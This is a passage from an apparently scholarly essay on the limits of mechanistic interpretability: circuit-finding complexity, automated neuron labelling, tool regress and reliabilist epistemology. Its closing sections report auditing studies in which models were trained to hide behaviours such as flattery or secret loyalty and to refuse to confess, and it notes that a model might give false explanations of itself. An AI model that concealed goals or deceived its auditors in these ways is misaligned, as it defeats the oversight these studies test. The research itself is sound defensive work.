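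One question is whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output on its own. For a single input, this problem is NP-complete. For all inputs at once, it is in a higher complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ, and is harder still because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. A network that takes 100 binary values has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible inputs to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem faithful on a set of test examples often fail on others.

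Another question is how to find a small set of neurons whose activations, when patched into the network's runs on other inputs, carry over one input's answer. A researcher can also test robustness by checking whether the network keeps its answer on a given input no matter which neurons are removed from a chosen group, up to some number. Robustness matters when a model has backups, like the heads that took over in GPT-2 small.

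| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most this size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Do a few patched neurons carry the answer over? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the answer survive the loss of neurons from this group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit works and has at least one neuron known to be indispensable? | Polynomial time | Unknown |

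#P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP, and coNP contains the problems in which a method can quickly check a proof that the answer is *no*. Adolfi and colleagues consider none of the first four questions tractable in general. The result about counting also makes identifiability harder to establish, since a researcher who has found one small circuit generally has no fast way to work out how many others there are.

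Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard even in networks with few layers. Approximation does not help much, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within whatever percentage of it a researcher chooses. Randomized methods that only have to be right most of the time face similar barriers.

Some useful questions are nevertheless tractable. One is how to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit (the last row of the table). One method is to remove neurons from the full network one by one until the output changes, then put the last neuron back. If removing every neuron would change the output, this takes at most 1,000 runs for a network with 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit still produces the original output and contains one neuron it needs to do so, but it may also contain hundreds it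 does not need. Adolfi and colleagues believe that a widely used automated method, which removes one component at a time, mostly finds circuits of this kind.

Testing robustness is feasible when the chosen group is small. In GPT-2 small, for example, a researcher could try all 2,048 combinations of the three name movers and eight backup name movers on each sentence. Finding which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not another is also easy. Researchers can convert the NP-complete questions into a standard logic problem called satisfiability, which existing methods often solve well in practice.

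### What hardness implies for "essential"

The complexity results apply to any agent that computes, including the fastest machine anyone could build. The limit they describe is therefore closer to Alvarado's agent-neutral opacity than to a limit on human memory or lifespan.

Finding a circuit is a different task from understanding it. For a single input, a small circuit that would take millions of years to find by trying every group of components may take minutes to check once someone has it. A lucky guess, a hint from the training process or a good theory could supply it. A description can be short enough to survey and still be very hard to discover. Durán and Formanek's standard would not count such a description as essentially opaque just because it took long to find. But if a circuit must work for all inputs, checking it may also be infeasible.

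Complexity classes also describe how the required work grows over an infinite family of networks, so they do not apply to a single network, whose smallest circuit is one fixed list of neurons. No result of this kind can show that a particular model, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, is opaque to anyone.

The results also concern the worst case. A proof of hardness typically encodes a known hard problem in a network's weights, and training may seldom or never produce such weights. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs solve many large instances because those instances have a helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure too, but they think the evidence so far is against it. Automated searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large, and different searches return different circuits.

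That evidence is weaker than they suggest. Poor search methods would also fail in networks that are easy to analyse, and searches would disagree if a network had several valid circuits, which Méloux and colleagues found can happen. In at least one encouraging case, Nanda's team found the mechanism of the addition network without testing all 2<sup>512</sup> possible groups of neurons, because they recognised waves in its weights and then knew where to look. Explanatory Optimism concerns systems that have learned something general, and a network built to encode an arbitrary puzzle may not have done so.

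## Automated interpretability and the opacity of its tools

Searching for circuits is hard, and a large model may contain millions of features, so researchers have automated much of the work. If explaining a network through circuits only moves its opacity elsewhere, the opacity has moved into these automated tools. How serious this is depends on how much of the tools' output a person can still check.

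Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. An automated pipeline for interpreting a language model typically learns a set of features, labels them, searches for the connections that matter to a task, and summarises the results.

### Learning the features

A sparse autoencoder's weights are no easier to read than those of the model it decomposes, but a person can examine a feature without knowing how training produced it. They can read the passages that activate it most, write new passages to test whether it responds, and ablate it.

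Bricken's team used an autoencoder trained on 8 billion data points to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Rabiza (2026) recounts in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that a person then rated features and neurons blind and found the features much more interpretable. This rating is evidence for the features that people can assess without following the autoencoder's training.

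Such checks take more work as the number of features grows. *DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size of a sparse autoencoder as 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls inspection by hand infeasible, which is too strong for the lower figure. At five minutes per feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would finish 16,384 features in about eight months and 262,144 in almost 11 years. The 30 million features of Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder would take 1,250 years.

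### Labelling them with a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label neurons instead of people. The team worked at OpenAI, and the network under study was GPT-2 XL, a relative of GPT-2 small with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and kept the 20 that activated a given neuron most.
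2. GPT-4, as the *explainer*, received such texts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4, now as the *simulator*, received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on two of ten tokens, "Paris" and "London", and 0 on the rest. If the label is "capital cities" and the simulator predicts 5 for both names and 0 elsewhere, the score is a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the label is "Paris" and the simulator predicts activity only on that token, the score is still 0.67, even though the label misses half of what the neuron responds to.

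Bills and colleagues also proposed a test by intervention. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, compared with the change when they used the neuron's average activation instead:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation).

If using the average shifts the predictions by 0.10 and using the simulation shifts them by 0.02, the score is 0.8. This test takes more computing time, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

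The labels were mostly poor. OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons and that just over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Most of those neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also did worse than human explainers. Scores improved slowly with larger explainer models but fell sharply when the network being explained was larger.

Part of the problem was that some neurons had several unrelated meanings, so the team also looked for directions that were easier to explain. They alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 for neurons to 0.718 for the directions. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the procedure selects directions that can be explained well, and the network may make little use of them.

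An explanation can also score well without showing what a neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It could be helping the network capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would score equally well either way. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, therefore test two separate claims: that a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and that it plays a causal role in how the network handles the concept. Applying these tests to GPT-4's explanations, they found fault with even the most confident ones, and they describe many of the best-performing explanations as very vague.

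### How reliable the labels are now

Researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, but they still use similar scores. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 even though the features never responded to new passages written to activate them. The way the passages were generated may explain three of these cases. The paper also shows that the score can be too low, with examples of low-scoring features that look perfectly interpretable to a human reader.

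The score also depends on details that have nothing to do with the feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a protocol that uses GPT-4 to write the labels but the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate activations from them, because OpenAI's public interface returned the necessary probabilities only for GPT-3.5. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), such choices account for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) discusses a related danger, structural shortcuts in the test data. For instance, if the passages that activate a feature were usually longer than the others, a simulator could score well by using length and ignoring the label.

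*C²R* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. GPT-5-mini judged from a label whether a feature would be active on unseen text, and matched human judges 97.3 per cent of the time. The correlation with the human judgements was lower, at 0.74, possibly because most features are inactive on most text. If 95 of 100 passages do not activate a feature, a judge who always answers "no" is right 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini's scores also correlated with GPT-5's at 0.81 to 0.94, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

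In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5 and Mistral Small each write labels and test the other's. Some of the test passages are difficult because a similar feature is active and the labelled one is not. Using models from different developers makes it less likely that a label works only as a private code between two copies of the same model, but it gives less protection against mistakes that both models picked up from similar training text.

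A person can still check any single label by writing a few sentences and looking at the feature's activations, which takes minutes and doesn't require trusting GPT-4. But Rabiza points out that a plain-language description helps only readers with the right background knowledge, and that some features are too subtle or abstract for any familiar word to describe.

### Searching for the connections

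Researchers search for circuits with a very different kind of tool. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that researchers who found circuits by hand all followed the same routine. These researchers chose a task and a set of prompts, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched connections one at a time to see which they could remove. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC.

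ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces what the connection carries with the activation from a contrasting prompt, then measures how far the remaining circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

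In one test, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the published circuit.

Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tested connections changed the result. It also tended to miss components that reduce performance, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues add that people had identified the circuits they used to judge ACDC's results, and that these circuits probably contain mistakes.

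Another weakness of the threshold is that it limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. With τ = 0.0001, nearly 32,000 deletions could together add a divergence of about 3.2. A person can check whether this has happened without following all those deletions, by running the finished circuit on the prompts and measuring the divergence once.

ACDC is also far less opaque than GPT-4. People wrote it, and its instructions fit on half a page. Only its run is too long to follow, as with Appel and Haken's program. Its output can also be short, and a researcher could examine 68 connections in about 11 hours at ten minutes each. ACDC doesn't determine what the connections do, a task Conmy and colleagues left to people.

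### Agents that write the explanation

Language-model agents now attempt this last step too. An early one, MAIA, experimented on image models by generating and editing pictures. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons with known functions, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of human experimenters.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to analyze circuits in language models. The agent receives a list of a circuit's components and has to work out what each one does. In each round it proposes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments, such as patching a head or printing its attention pattern. Once it has described every component, Claude groups those with similar functions. GPT-5 then tries to match the descriptions to the ones human researchers had published.

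On six published circuit analyses, the agent came fairly close to the experts. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed batch of results and asked for an answer immediately, did about as well, so the agent's average of 14.2 tool calls per component brought no consistent gain. Haklay and colleagues also found signs that Claude had memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A correct description may therefore depend little on the experiments that supposedly support it.

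The experts were sometimes wrong too. They had labelled one head in a Pythia model a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. When Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. Here an opaque tool raised a doubt that people could settle with a simple count.

The agent's experiments are open to inspection. It made 6,382 tool calls across the study, and a person who spent two minutes on each could review them all in a little over five working weeks. That person could also repeat any of the experiments, but could not observe how Claude got from the results to its conclusion. Although the agent writes out a rationale for each experiment, that rationale is another output of the same opaque model.

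To avoid relying on experts or memorised answers, Haklay and colleagues propose testing whether components that supposedly share a function can replace each other in the network. This test is more like ACDC's final measurement than like an evaluation by GPT-5.

### Learning from the model in conversation

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that people could learn about a language model by talking to it. The model would track what the person knows and adapt its explanations to match. They hope people could learn concepts this way that no human has had before. Researchers have already extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A conversational version of this teaching could track what a player already understands and set puzzles just beyond it.

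This would address the problem of missing concepts, but it provides weak evidence about mechanisms. A grandmaster who wins more games after learning a new concept has good reason to think the concept is useful, but neither the wins nor a fluent explanation shows that AlphaZero computes with it.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important behaviour and that the method depends on a cooperative model, so they consider mechanistic methods better suited to high-stakes work such as looking for deception. They also note that conversations are hard to reproduce, because each person's replies shape what comes next, and they recommend ending with a written summary that others can examine.

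They also describe "open-model surgery", in which researchers ablate or amplify parts of a model while questioning it, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A model that gave false explanations would have to keep them consistent with what the interventions showed. Most of the justification for any conclusion would come from the interventions, since they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

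### The regress of tools

Suppose GPT-4 labels a feature as responding to legal language. The reader can understand the label but doesn't have the steps that support it. Another model could explain how GPT-4 arrived at the label, but the reader would then need an explanation of that model, so adding models never provides the missing steps.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 is thought to have about 1.75 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so outsiders can neither access its steps nor hope to survey them. If this method only moves the opacity from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4, it leaves more opacity than there was before.

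Schliesser describes a similar pattern in institutions. A ruler who cannot be everywhere sets up a bureaucracy to keep informed. The bureaucracy is itself hard to survey, so the ruler needs specialists and auditors to supervise it. He expects language models to speed up this cycle by replacing steps that people could survey with ones that need further supervision. Costs and diminishing returns eventually limit the growth but do not make the result more transparent.

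The regress ends if someone can check a conclusion without using another opaque tool. It also ends if they accept a tool because it has been reliable in the past, as Durán and Formanek would allow. That record is a reason to trust the tool's label, but it doesn't explain how the tool produced the label.

### Finding and checking

The best reply to the regress is that people do not need to understand how someone found an answer if they can check it. Philosophers have argued about this since Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four colour theorem.

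In 1979 Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this unsurveyable proof relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning cannot establish this premise, because it is a claim about equipment. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the theorem only empirically, as they might know the result of an experiment.

Duede and Davey side with the philosopher Tyler Burge, who disagreed. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday may rely on that memory without testing it first, unless they have a reason for doubt, and the remembered proof is still what supports the lemma. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it carried out their own method. He contrasted this with a genius whose reasoning nobody can follow. A long record of correct answers would justify believing the genius, but only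 inductively.

By this standard, ACDC is like Appel and Haken's program because it repeats what human researchers did by hand. GPT-4 is like the genius, except that it is right much less often.

Duede and Davey argue that people can still gain mathematical knowledge with the help of an opaque machine. Suppose a language model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the proof is too long for people to read. They can write a program that checks whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a standard rule. If the program finds no error, they know the theorem is true. They haven't read the proof and don't know how the model found it, but they understand exactly what the checker does.

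One of their examples is very simple to check. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of digits from 0 to 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For lists of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 points until researchers used a language model to write and improve programs that generate such sets, one of which produced a set of 512. Any two points determine the third that would break the rule, so a checker has to try only 130,816 pairs. A short program can do this almost instantly, and a person spending ten seconds on each pair would need about nine weeks of full-time work.

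Interpretability has comparable cases. The swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku tests a claim from an attribution graph without anyone having to understand the transcoder. The compact proofs for small networks are even stronger checks. The table compares what different claims require:

| Claim | What found it | How to check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graphs of Appel and Haken need only four colours | A program that follows a human method | Examine the program and run it again | Code that people can read |
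| A set of 512 points is a cap set | A language model that writes programs | Try every pair of points | Simple arithmetic |
| 68 connections are enough for a task | ACDC | Run the circuit on the prompts | The choice of prompts and replacement activations |
| A feature responds to legal language | A language model | Write new sentences and look at the activations | The choice of sentences |
| 30 million labels are correct | A language model | Have another language model test them | The second model |

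### Where checking fails

A proof checker works because mathematicians have agreed exactly what counts as a correct step. There is no such agreement about which sentences count as "legal language", so two careful people can disagree about whether a feature fits the label. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language. A computer could then test an explanation without interpreting it. But a program that predicts a feature's activations perfectly may be as hard to read as the feature.

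Large numbers cause a different problem. Someone who cannot check 30 million labels can check a random sample without using an opaque tool. If 360 of 400 labels are right, the true share is probably between 87 and 93 per cent. But at 90 per cent, three million labels would be wrong, and the check would have found only 40 of them. Rare features are even harder to find this way. If ten of the 30 million features were dangerous, the chance that a sample of 400 included one would be about 1 in 7,500.

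A trained model can check every feature label, but that model is opaque too. If it made 15 decisions about each of 30 million features and disagreed with people at GPT-5-mini's rate of 2.7 per cent, there would be about 12 million disagreements. People could not review them all, and without human answers for every case they would not know which decisions to review. A second model would help only if it made different mistakes.

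Finally, it is easier to check what a tool has found than that it has missed nothing. Ablation can confirm that a reported feature contributes to deception, but when a tool reports no such feature, there is nothing to ablate. A complete explanation of a model always includes the claim that whatever it leaves out does not matter. The compact proofs can establish this for tiny networks, but nobody has a comparable method for a large language model.

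Duede and Davey leave open whether transparent checkers could do for the rest of science what they do for mathematics. In interpretability, such checkers can already do this for narrow claims about particular components, but the relocation argument still holds for an account of a whole model.

### Working backwards from a failure

Schliesser worries mainly about what happens after something goes wrong. Engineers learn a great deal from disasters by reverse engineering, reconstructing hidden causes from the traces they left. Airliners carry flight recorders for this purpose, and investigators may reassemble the wreckage. When a process that includes a language model fails, investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed, but not which instruction or internal state produced that output. Schliesser knows of no flight recorder for language models and doubts whether one could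 be built at a reasonable cost.

Interpreting the record of a model's run should be harder than making it. A company that keeps the weights, the full input and the random choices made during a run can repeat the run and save every activation. Interpretation is easier in an investigation than in a general audit, because an investigation concerns one output and perhaps a few dozen components, which people can test by intervening on them. Today's tools often fail even at this, as the attribution graphs did for about three quarters of prompts.

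In the comments on Schliesser's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran objects that relying on human experts involves much the same opacity. D. S. Battistoli replies that an auditor can question the members of a bureaucracy afterwards but cannot reconstruct how a language model produced an output. Schliesser broadly agrees with Battistoli but does not rule out that a model's internal steps may one day be easier to audit. The successful interventions on Haiku suggest he is right not to rule this out.

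Schliesser also quotes his teacher George Smith, a philosopher who worked as a specialist in turbine failures, on the principle that in aviation, failure to rule out a possible cause of a crash can be reason enough to guard against it. Similarly, an unconfirmed label from an opaque tool could justify adding a precaution, because a false alarm may do little harm, but the tool's failure to find a problem could not justify removing a precaution.

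## Trust in opaque systems and what partial transparency adds

Most people who rely on a computer's result have not checked how the computer produced it and never will. Durán and Formanek accept this because they regard most scientific computation as essentially opaque. They argue that a person can still be justified in believing the result if the process behind it is reliable.

### Computational reliabilism

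Their starting point is process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In Goldman's view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. A single success is not enough. Goldman compares a good espresso from a reliable machine with an equally good one from a bad machine that happened to work. Only the first cup is a reason to expect another good one tomorrow. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to simulations:

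*If person S believes claim p at time t because of process m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p at t.*

A person doesn't need to know any of the simulation's steps, so the number of steps no longer matters. The simulation is as opaque as before, but its opacity no longer makes the person's belief in its result unjustified.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the principle to algorithms in general, including neural networks. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic *system* generated it. The system includes the practices of specifying, coding, using and maintaining the algorithm. Durán defines reliability by how a system would perform over an appropriate range of cases, rather than by its past record alone. A network with a perfect record on easy cases may therefore be unreliable.

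Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, find two gaps in the theory. The first is that it leaves out the person reading the output, who is part of the process that produces the belief. In their example, a robot helping police search a suspected bomb laboratory reports "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable process for another.

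The second gap is that nobody has said how often a process must be right to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt think this depends on what is at stake. If acting on a wrong result does 999 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, relying on the system does more good than harm on average only when it is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Four sources of reliability

Since nobody can survey the process, evidence of its reliability has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek name four sources, which they consider unequal in strength.

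*Verification and validation* are among the stronger grounds for trusting an opaque system. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. Engineers can verify a neural network's training code and arithmetic. But outside exact tasks such as modular addition, they have no definition of the right answer to verify the trained network against. Most of the evidence has to come from validation, which means testing the network on examples that were not in its training data and whose answers people know.

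*Robustness analysis* means checking whether different models agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into geographical cells. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population affected. A developer could train several networks with different designs and compare their answers. If two networks are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25 per cent of cases, but if they learned the same mistakes from the same data, both could be wrong in 5 per cent.

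The third source is *a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations*. Techniques that work tend to survive, and engineers learn to avoid those that failed. For a neural network, the relevant history covers its design, its training method and earlier versions. Retraining changes the weights, so an earlier version's record is only indirect evidence about the new one. A record in one place may also not carry over to another. Durán cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the US market, but only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

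*Expert knowledge* is a weak basis for trust on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It matters more when data are scarce, as in climate science. Experts can vouch for the theory built into a simulation. With a neural network, they choose the data and judge whether the outputs are plausible, but they usually have no comparable theory to vouch for.

### When high accuracy is not enough

Durán's later work sorts the evidence for reliability into three types: technical performance, sound scientific practice, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. His main example shows why he thinks performance is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained an image network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen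 non-criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of faces correctly, which is not strictly what AUC measures.

When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had probably found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that its output still doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any research on them.

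He adds that transparency would not have helped, because it is circular to justify an output by citing the functions that computed it. This is a fair objection to using a mechanism to support an output, but a mechanism can also count against one. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, mentions a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this has good reason to distrust the classifier, whatever its test score. He concedes in a footnote to the later chapter that an explanation could in principle show that the face classifier ignored scientifically relevant features. Knowing even a small part of a mechanism can therefore provide strong evidence that a system is unreliable, although showing that it is reliable would take much more.

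### A chain without a known end

Durán and Formanek require more than Goldman, whose theory does not require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. A researcher who relies on a verification method, for instance, must be able to give reasons for thinking that it works. Those reasons depend on further methods, which need justifying in turn. In their example, a random number generator sets the starting positions in a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If the generator is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation, even if the rest of it works well. In a footnote, they ask where this chain of reliable processes ends and admit that they cannot answer.

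In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine plans to use machine learning to analyse data from the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes. They find that some of these uses are problematic because of simulations of hot plasma around black holes, earlier in the chain of analysis, rather than because the learned models are opaque. These simulations, which are used to interpret the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are themselves opaque.

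An interpretability result obtained with opaque tools rests on a similar chain. Suppose a sparse autoencoder isolates a feature in a language model, a second language model labels it as a feature for deception, a third tests the label, and an agent concludes that the original model has such a feature. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right only about 81 per cent of the time. By Durán and Formanek's standard, the auditor needs reasons to trust every step, and the regress of tools means those reasons may depend on yet another opaque model.

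The auditor could instead test the whole chain at once by running it on models with known flaws and counting how often its conclusion is right. This avoids estimating each step separately, but the auditor still needs a reason to think that the next model resembles the tested ones.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys came to think that an algorithm's reliability depends on more than how often it is right. In a 2020 talk, he argued that people should stop calling an algorithm reliable if its rare mistakes are grave enough, even though they barely affect its success rate. He called such mistakes statistically insignificant but serious errors.

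Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's Flight 501, the software tried to store a horizontal velocity that was too large for a 16-bit integer, which can hold no number above 32,767. The rocket was lost about 37 seconds after launch.

Durán replies to the objection by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when people run the algorithm again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. If the error was random, they may treat it as bad luck and still consider the algorithm reliable.

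This test does not suit neural networks well. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling normally gives the same answer to the same input, so almost all of its mistakes count as systematic. But chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 1 per cent of the time, a single rerun will miss the problem 99 times out of 100, even though the cause of the dangerous answer lies in the weights.

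Durán traces systematic errors to faults in the evidence for reliability, and recommends a different response to each:

- The evidence may be *inadequate* because it holds only under certain conditions. A face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. Its users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system.
- The evidence may be *incorrect*, as when Wu and Zhang relied on facial traits to identify criminals. People may go on using a piece of evidence only until something better becomes available that undermines it.
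- Some evidence may be *missing*. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán wants the relevant community to debate such outputs and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment of the system.

He admits that these conditions will probably not cover every case. They also work only once someone has noticed a problem. For example, users won't know to suspend their trust in a face recognition system when people wear masks if it hasn't occurred to them that masks matter.

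Testing in advance can find some problems but is poor at ruling out rare ones. After three million tests without a grave error, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur less than once in a million uses. At just under that rate, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day would still make almost 100 grave errors daily.

### Mistakes that ordinary tests miss

That calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use. Kästner and Crook object that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, with 256 levels for each colour, can take more than 10<sup>362,000</sup> forms. Ordinary tests had missed CLIP's mistake over the apple labelled "phone". That mistake was harmless, but Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

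They conclude that mechanistic interpretability is a "necessary complementary strategy" to testing, but their example shows only that it is useful. A single photograph of an apple with a label stuck on it could have revealed the mistake. Thinking of that test is difficult, and researchers who know that certain neurons in CLIP respond to both pictures and written words have a good reason to try it. They would still need the photographs to find out how often the label overrides the object.

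### What auditing experiments have found

Researchers can measure whether a partial view of a model's mechanisms helps people judge it. One common method is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors try to find it. Marks and colleagues used such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Amodei's example of teams finding a planted flaw was a similar exercise. But success with an interpretability tool doesn't show that a team needed it, since they might have found the flaw just by questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

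Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly compared interpretability tools with behavioural testing in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly published language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some copies were trained on sample conversations that displayed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

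The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
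|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts on which the model writes the *user's* next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts with the first words of the model's answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A way of pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to generate varied prompts, and none used the internals of the model under study. The same techniques without the generated prompts did no better than chat alone.

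Tools that read or change activations helped in some cases. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that were trained on documents and trained not to confess by the weaker method. For models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. The more successful tools included "activation oracles", which describe activations in words and did better than chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours.

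Part of the problem was how the agent used the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent succeed. The agent underused some tools, had trouble separating useful output from noise, or failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. A human expert or a stronger agent might have done better with the same tools. The results are good evidence that an agent of this kind finds planted behaviours more often with varied prompts than with current interpretability tools, but they do not show that the activations contained no more useful information.

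The scoring was also generous, because an agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as successful. In practice, someone would have to work out which guess was right. Since every model had a hidden behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model that had none.

*Pando* proposes a more controlled comparison. Its models follow a known decision tree, so researchers know exactly how each model should behave. They also control whether auditors can see the model's explanations of itself, and they limit the number of prompts because auditors with unlimited prompts may work out the tree without any interpretability tool. The benchmark measures how well auditors predict the model's behaviour, which is closer to a test of understanding than naming a flaw is.

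*Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions. It warns that results from planted behaviours can depend heavily on how researchers planted them, and may not carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training. *AuditBench* supports the first part of this warning. The best tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker method of discouraging confession, but gave little advantage on models trained on conversations with the stronger method.

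### Interpretability as a fifth source

In these experiments, interpretability is one more way to find out whether a system is reliable. Computational reliabilism is compatible with this use, because Durán does not claim that his list of evidence is complete, and Schmidt and Blatt think an assessor may need some knowledge of a system's inner workings. A circuit that has passed an intervention test is evidence about how the network will behave, just as a test score is.

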